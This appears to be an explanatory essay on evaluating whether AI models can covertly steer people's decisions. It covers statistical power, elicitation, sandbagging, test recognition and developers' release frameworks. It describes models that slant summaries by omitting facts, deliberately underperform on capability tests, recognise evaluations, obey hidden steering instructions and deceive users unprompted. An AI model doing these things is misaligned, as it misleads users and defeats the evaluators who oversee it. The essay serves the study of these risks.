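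An experiment with a single short session probably overstates the danger from a model that often misleads people on matters where they later learn the truth. It probably understates the danger from a model that rarely misleads them, because participants haven't had time to come to rely on it. Testing this would take a study that followed people for months, planted occasional errors in the model's answers, and regularly measured how often people checked those answers.

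### A second signature

Companies seldom let one person sign a large contract alone. A second reviewer could catch the steering by ranking the suppliers from the supplier file, without reading the summary, and comparing conclusions with the manager. If they disagreed, one of them would have to explain why, and the audit would probably come up.

Written records could reveal a pattern that no single purchase shows. The company would need to keep the bids, the summary and the final decision for each contract. Suppose two suppliers compete for 20 contracts and look about equally good in the original files. If the chatbot chose between them at random, there would be only about a 4% chance of it recommending the same supplier 15 or more times. A split like that would justify reading a few of the files in full, though it wouldn't prove that someone had planted a hidden objective, since the model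 might just favor lower prices.

These safeguards fail when everyone relies on the same model. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of missing the failed audit. Two independent reviewers have a 49% chance of both missing it, and three have a 34% chance of all missing it. But if they all read only the same summary, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. Asking the chatbot to check its own summary may not help either.

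A reviewer who reads only the manager's final memo could be reassured by it even if its recommendation is wrong. In the BCG experiment, recommendations written with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those written without it, but they scored higher for coherence (about 7, compared with 5.9).

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some evidence for checking with different models. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six fictional patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which was based on the average rating from three models of different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's,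 with a margin of error of about 6 points. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light, or whether three copies of one model would have worked as well.

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, a Claude model and a Gemini model, all three failed on the hardest one. Shared gaps in knowledge make it harder to catch unintentional errors by using several models. They matter less for catching steering, because a company that hides an instruction in its own chatbot does not control the instructions given to its competitors' chatbots.

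In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that, in one of its own tests, an AI agent with live internet access had pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer had refused. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, in response, cybersecurity specialists warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

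Experiments in which people decide without colleagues overstate the danger of AI steering for a company whose reviewers read the original documents. They may understate it for a company whose reviewers all read the same summary, because several approvals can make a bad decision look well checked and make it harder to reopen.

### Knowing that it is a study

People who know they are in an experiment may suspect a trick. The bookshop participants had agreed to research that might involve deception, and the quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful. The manager has had no such warning about her chatbot. She is probably less wary than they were, which would make these experiments understate the danger.

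Other features of a study can make participants easier to steer than they would be in real life. They may assume that researchers wouldn't let a chatbot do them real harm, or follow its advice because they think the study wants them to. They also give it more attention than it might get elsewhere. Moody notes in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that participants in one set of persuasion studies talked for 14 minutes on average, and doubts that people engage so sincerely with other viewpoints in daily life.

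Evidence from ordinary work is scarce, but one trial suggests that professionals may rely on AI less at work than in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that physicians wrote in real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two groups of notes, and the researchers found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But those assessments contained no planted errors. If they mostly matched what the physicians would have written anyway, the two groups of notes would have looked the same even if the physicians had followed the chatbot closely.

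The extra attention also matters less for some kinds of steering than for others. A chatbot that has to persuade someone needs a long conversation, which it may not get at work. A summary can steer the manager without one, because reading it once and moving on is enough for her to miss the audit.

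## What can a developer conclude from a weak or null result?

Suppose the developer of the purchasing manager's chatbot tests whether the model could steer people toward supplier B. Participants with the steering model choose supplier A almost as often as the control group, and the developer decides that the model is safe to release. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The researchers told the model to steer people toward the wrong choice.
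2. The model tried as well as it could.
3. The participants were no harder to mislead than real users.
4. The model barely changed their choices, or they noticed what it was doing.
5. So there is little risk of the model covertly steering real users.

The conclusion depends on all four statements above. If the developer is 90% confident in each, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. If any of them is false, the experiment is no longer a good reason to call the model safe, though that wouldn't mean the model is dangerous.

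### How many people it takes to see a small effect

A study can find no effect because the model has none or because too few people took part. A study's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

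In the fund experiment, 64% of investors without advice chose the better fund. The table uses 64% as the control group's rate and shows how many people a study would need to detect drops of different sizes from that rate.

| Real fall in correct choices | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 45 people per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 29 points (64% to 35%) | about 45 | 80% |
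| 10 points (64% to 54%) | about 380 | 16% |
| 5 points (64% to 59%) | about 1,500 | 7% |

A rough formula gives nearly the same numbers. If p is the control group's rate, q the steered group's rate, and both are fractions, the number of people needed per group is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Detecting a 10-point fall requires 7.85 × (0.230 + 0.248) / 0.01, or about 376, people per group. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large requires about four times as many people.

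A study with 45 people per group could therefore detect an effect like the one in the fund experiment, but it would miss a 10-point fall in correct choices about five times out of six. If 29 of 45 people chose correctly in the control group and 27 of 45 did with the steering model, the difference wouldn't be significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from a 24-point fall to a 16-point rise. Reporting this result as "no effect" rather than "no significant effect" would be inaccurate. Anthropic reported no significant effect for its subtler models in 2024, but its announcement doesn't give this range, so readers can't tell how large an effect the experiment ruled out.

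A developer that wants to claim the effect is small should decide in advance how large a fall in correct decisions it could accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. With 1,500 people per group and correct-decision rates of 64% and 63%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 4.4 points to a rise of about 2.4. That would support a claim that the true fall is less than 5 points. A 5-point fall would mean 50,000 more wrong decisions in every million, so whether it is acceptable depends on how many people use the model and for what.

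A comparison between models can also miss a real difference because the sample is too small. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its release test. Of the 610 participants, 421 were in the steering condition and 189 read cards. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, a comparison on a yes-or-no outcome near 50% would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more.

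Comparing each model only with its predecessor could also hide a gradual rise. If four releases in a row each added 4 points, a comparison of this size would probably miss each increase, but the total would be 16 points. Google DeepMind also compares its models against one-sided cards, which could reveal the trend if the cards stayed the same.

### Did the model really try?

Elicitation is the effort researchers make to get a model to show the ability a test is measuring. Without enough elicitation, a capable model can look harmless. For example, a model told to favour supplier B might refuse to give a recommendation, recommend B but list the failed audit among its drawbacks, or tell the manager that someone had instructed it to promote B.

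The average effect shrinks if the model doesn't always follow its instructions to steer people. Suppose a model lowers correct choices by 20 points when it complies, but complies in only half of its conversations. The average drop is then 10 points, and the study needs about 380 people per group to detect it instead of 96. Researchers can read the transcripts to see how often this happens, but they can't fix it by dropping the conversations in which the model refused. It may have refused mainly when participants asked probing questions, in which case the remaining participants would be less careful than the control group. It is better to test the instructions in a pilot and choose the most effective ones before the main study.

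A developer that tests only one way of giving a model a hidden objective could mistake resistance to that approach for a general inability to steer people. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) found, in a test without human participants, that the same hidden objective could produce advice leaning in opposite directions on average, depending on how the model received it. The difference between the two ways of giving the objective went in the same direction in 22 of 25 fictional choices.

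Anthropic's 2024 results leave a similar gap. A version between its most aggressive model and the subtler ones might have changed decisions without making people suspicious. To argue that no version could do this, researchers would have to search for the most effective one, as someone trying to misuse the model would.

A refusal is still evidence of safety, but it suggests that the model won't steer people under those instructions, not that it can't. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on plainly harmful topics. In tests of earlier models in August 2025, even the most cautious one tried in about a quarter of such cases. But Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the five models in the bookshop experiment, where instructions to push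 sponsored books worked well and the researchers found no significant differences between models. A model that refuses to promote violence may not treat promoting a novel or a supplier as harmful.

Refusals also have to withstand hidden instructions designed to overcome them. In an automated audit by xAI, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of scenarios in which it acted as an agent, and in 32% when hidden instructions encouraged it to. The older Grok 4 cooperated in 16% with or without such encouragement. xAI describes the change as a side effect of making the model better at following such instructions. An improvement that makes a chatbot more useful to the company that sets it up could therefore also make it easier for that company to turn the chatbot against its users.

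For its release test, Google DeepMind told Gemini 3 Pro which position to promote and gave it manipulative techniques it could choose to use. That is a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, though a determined company could spend months refining its instructions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, says that tests need to be conservative because others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing them. For a steering test, that would mean treating the measured effect as a lower limit on what the model could do for someone with more time.

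### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do worse in a test because it recognises the test and holds back. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic studied it alongside human decision sabotage in 2024. Its researchers trained a model to do badly when tested for dangerous abilities, and the model's performance on those tests dropped to 36.1% of its normal level. Safety training meant to reverse this then raised it to 95.6%.

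The experiment shows that a model can hide most of an ability from a test, and that further training can bring most of it back. It doesn't show that models do this without being taught, because the researchers taught this one to do it. It also doesn't show that further training would work on a newer model that had learned to hide an ability without being taught.

More recent evidence gives developers some reason to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 said in 9% of cases that it might be in a test, about as often as its two predecessors. xAI adds that the model could have been aware of a test without saying so. A developer can count how often a model mentions being tested, but a low count is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

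Some models have also become better at working out their own circumstances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a success rate of almost 100% on three such challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. In one, the model has to discover that a setting limits the length of its answers, then change the setting. The model was less consistent on other challenges and stayed below the level that would have triggered a closer look. This ability might help a model recognise an experiment, but the challenges don't test whether it does so or whether it then behaves differently.

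In steering experiments with human participants, the messages come from real people and look much like ordinary use, which makes the test harder for a model to recognize. But an instruction to mislead someone about a fictional company's suppliers is itself a clue that the model is being tested. A model that recognized the test might hold back, so that the results understated the danger. It might also push harder, because nobody can be harmed in a fictional scenario.

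Developers can look for signs of both. They could run the study with an obviously artificial scenario and a realistic one, and compare how hard the model pushes in each. They could also tell the model to argue for the right answer. If it persuades people well then but hardly at all when misleading them, it may be holding back, although the right answer may also just be easier to argue for. None of the human experiments on covert steering described so far reported such a check.

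### Replacing people with another model

The conditions of a study can make participants easier or harder to mislead than they would be at work. Results also depend on who the participants are. The results Google DeepMind published for the release of Gemini 3 Pro came from participants in the UK, and a larger Google DeepMind study later found that people in India responded differently. A weak effect in one country is therefore limited evidence that the effect would be weak in another.

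Some developers test their models on other models instead of people. xAI used a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get a second model to say a codeword. The first model can't use the codeword, and it loses if the second model guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly even at a particularly simple manipulation test.

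That conclusion is justified only if there is reason to think the game predicts influence over people, and xAI's document doesn't give one. Tricking a model into saying a word is a different skill from writing a summary that leaves out a safety audit. A busy manager who trusts the chatbot may also be easier to mislead than a model that can spend the whole game looking for a trick. The low score is consistent with low risk, but on its own it is very weak evidence about whether Grok 4.20 could steer a purchasing decision.

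Other tests use a model to play an ordinary user. Akbulut and colleagues ran conversations with both real and simulated participants, and found higher rates of manipulative cues in the simulated conversations, whether or not they had told Gemini to use such cues. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. A developer that relied on the simulated conversations would have overestimated how often its model used these cues with people.

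Developers can't rely on that overestimate as a margin of safety, because the number of cues didn't predict how many people changed their minds, and the simulation gives no estimate of how many would have. Simulating more conversations doesn't help either. With 100,000 simulated users, a developer could measure the effect on them to a fraction of a point and still not know the effect on people.

Simulated users are cheap, though, and nobody is harmed if the manipulation succeeds. A developer looking for effective instructions can try hundreds of versions on them, then test the few most promising in a study with people. Google DeepMind similarly uses simulated conversations to measure how often a model manipulates, and relies mainly on its human study to decide whether the model has come close to a dangerous level.

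### A strong result doesn't show what a model would do unprompted

Suppose the model instead steers 30% of participants to supplier B without their noticing. The developer has learned that the model can do this when researchers tell it to, but not that it would steer a manager whose chatbot had no such instruction.

A company that sets up a chatbot could give the model the same motive through its instructions, so the developer might ban such instructions, check for them, and train the model to refuse them or tell the user about them. These measures wouldn't necessarily stop a model that had developed its own goal, because there would be no instruction to find. To detect that, the developer would have to look at what the model does when nobody has told it to mislead anyone.

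Developers use separate tests to check whether a model tends to deceive people or act against users. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", in scenarios where deceiving people could give it an advantage. Google DeepMind's own experts judged that this could affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, down from 23% for Grok 4.

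Those findings come from artificial situations that put pressure on the model, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use. But they help show whether a model deceives people unprompted, which a steering experiment leaves open. A developer needs both kinds of evidence, and either kind can be reassuring. A model that steers people well but shows no sign of doing so unprompted may be safe if its instructions are carefully controlled. A model that sometimes deceives people unprompted may do limited damage if it is bad at it, but that reassurance ends when a more capable model replaces it.

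### From a test result to a release decision

Samadi points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that developers draw conclusions from evidence differently in different documents. The system card for a new model presents test results to the public, while a policy framework sets the rules for acting on them. A result that looks modest in a system card can matter a great deal if a framework makes the release depend on it.

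Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule for manipulation. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" to its framework for manipulative models that could be misused to cause severe harm. To reach this level, a model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and it must be reasonable to expect severe additional harm as a result. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the level. It describes the manipulation level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

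If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable, reasoning that the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning is close to the five-step argument above and raises the same doubts about elicitation, participants and sample size. The alert threshold is partly a response to those doubts. If a model stays below it, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level either. That assumption could fail if abilities improved faster than expected or if the test had underestimated them. The framework allows for more frequent tests when progress speeds up.

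By this standard, a model can pass with a large measured effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, the highest odds ratio for belief change compared with a non-AI baseline was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If the baseline changed the minds of 35% of people, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean the model changed the minds of about 66%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold. This means that it judged the effect to be smaller than severe harm would require, not that it found hardly any effect. The model card doesn't state the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the framework's levels.

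The outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro had a similar limit. Testers used about 75,000 prompts to check whether the model would help with things like radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. But a search for overt harm would probably miss the supplier summary, because every sentence in it is true.

The framework has one level for people who misuse a model to manipulate others, and another for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Human decision sabotage falls partly under both, since a dishonest company or a model pursuing its own aims could use the same skill. The developer would therefore learn something about both risks from a test in which human participants make a decision that has a correct answer.

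Anthropic gives such tests a more limited role. It wrote in 2024 that they estimate a model's chance of succeeding at sabotage under a given level of safeguards, suspicion and oversight. A weak result would therefore need to be reassessed if users became more trusting or oversight became looser. In its later sabotage reports, the company argues that the risk is low mainly because it has found no tendency to sabotage in its models, so a weak steering effect would be at most a supporting reason.

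OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its usage policies and its rules for how models should behave. After that, no persuasion result, strong or weak, could trigger safeguards under the framework.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act, requires developers who sign it to assess four large-scale risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say that both documents define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They note that Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

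An experiment can't test that standard directly, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants. They measure small losses or changes of opinion instead, and someone has to judge what the same influence would do to a pension or an election. A weak result doesn't settle that judgement, because a small effect on a harmless choice could still be serious if a chatbot had the same effect on thousands of important choices. Akbulut and colleagues therefore argue that, before release, developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. For the supplier summary, the measure would have to count the missing audit, which the eight cues in their study would not.
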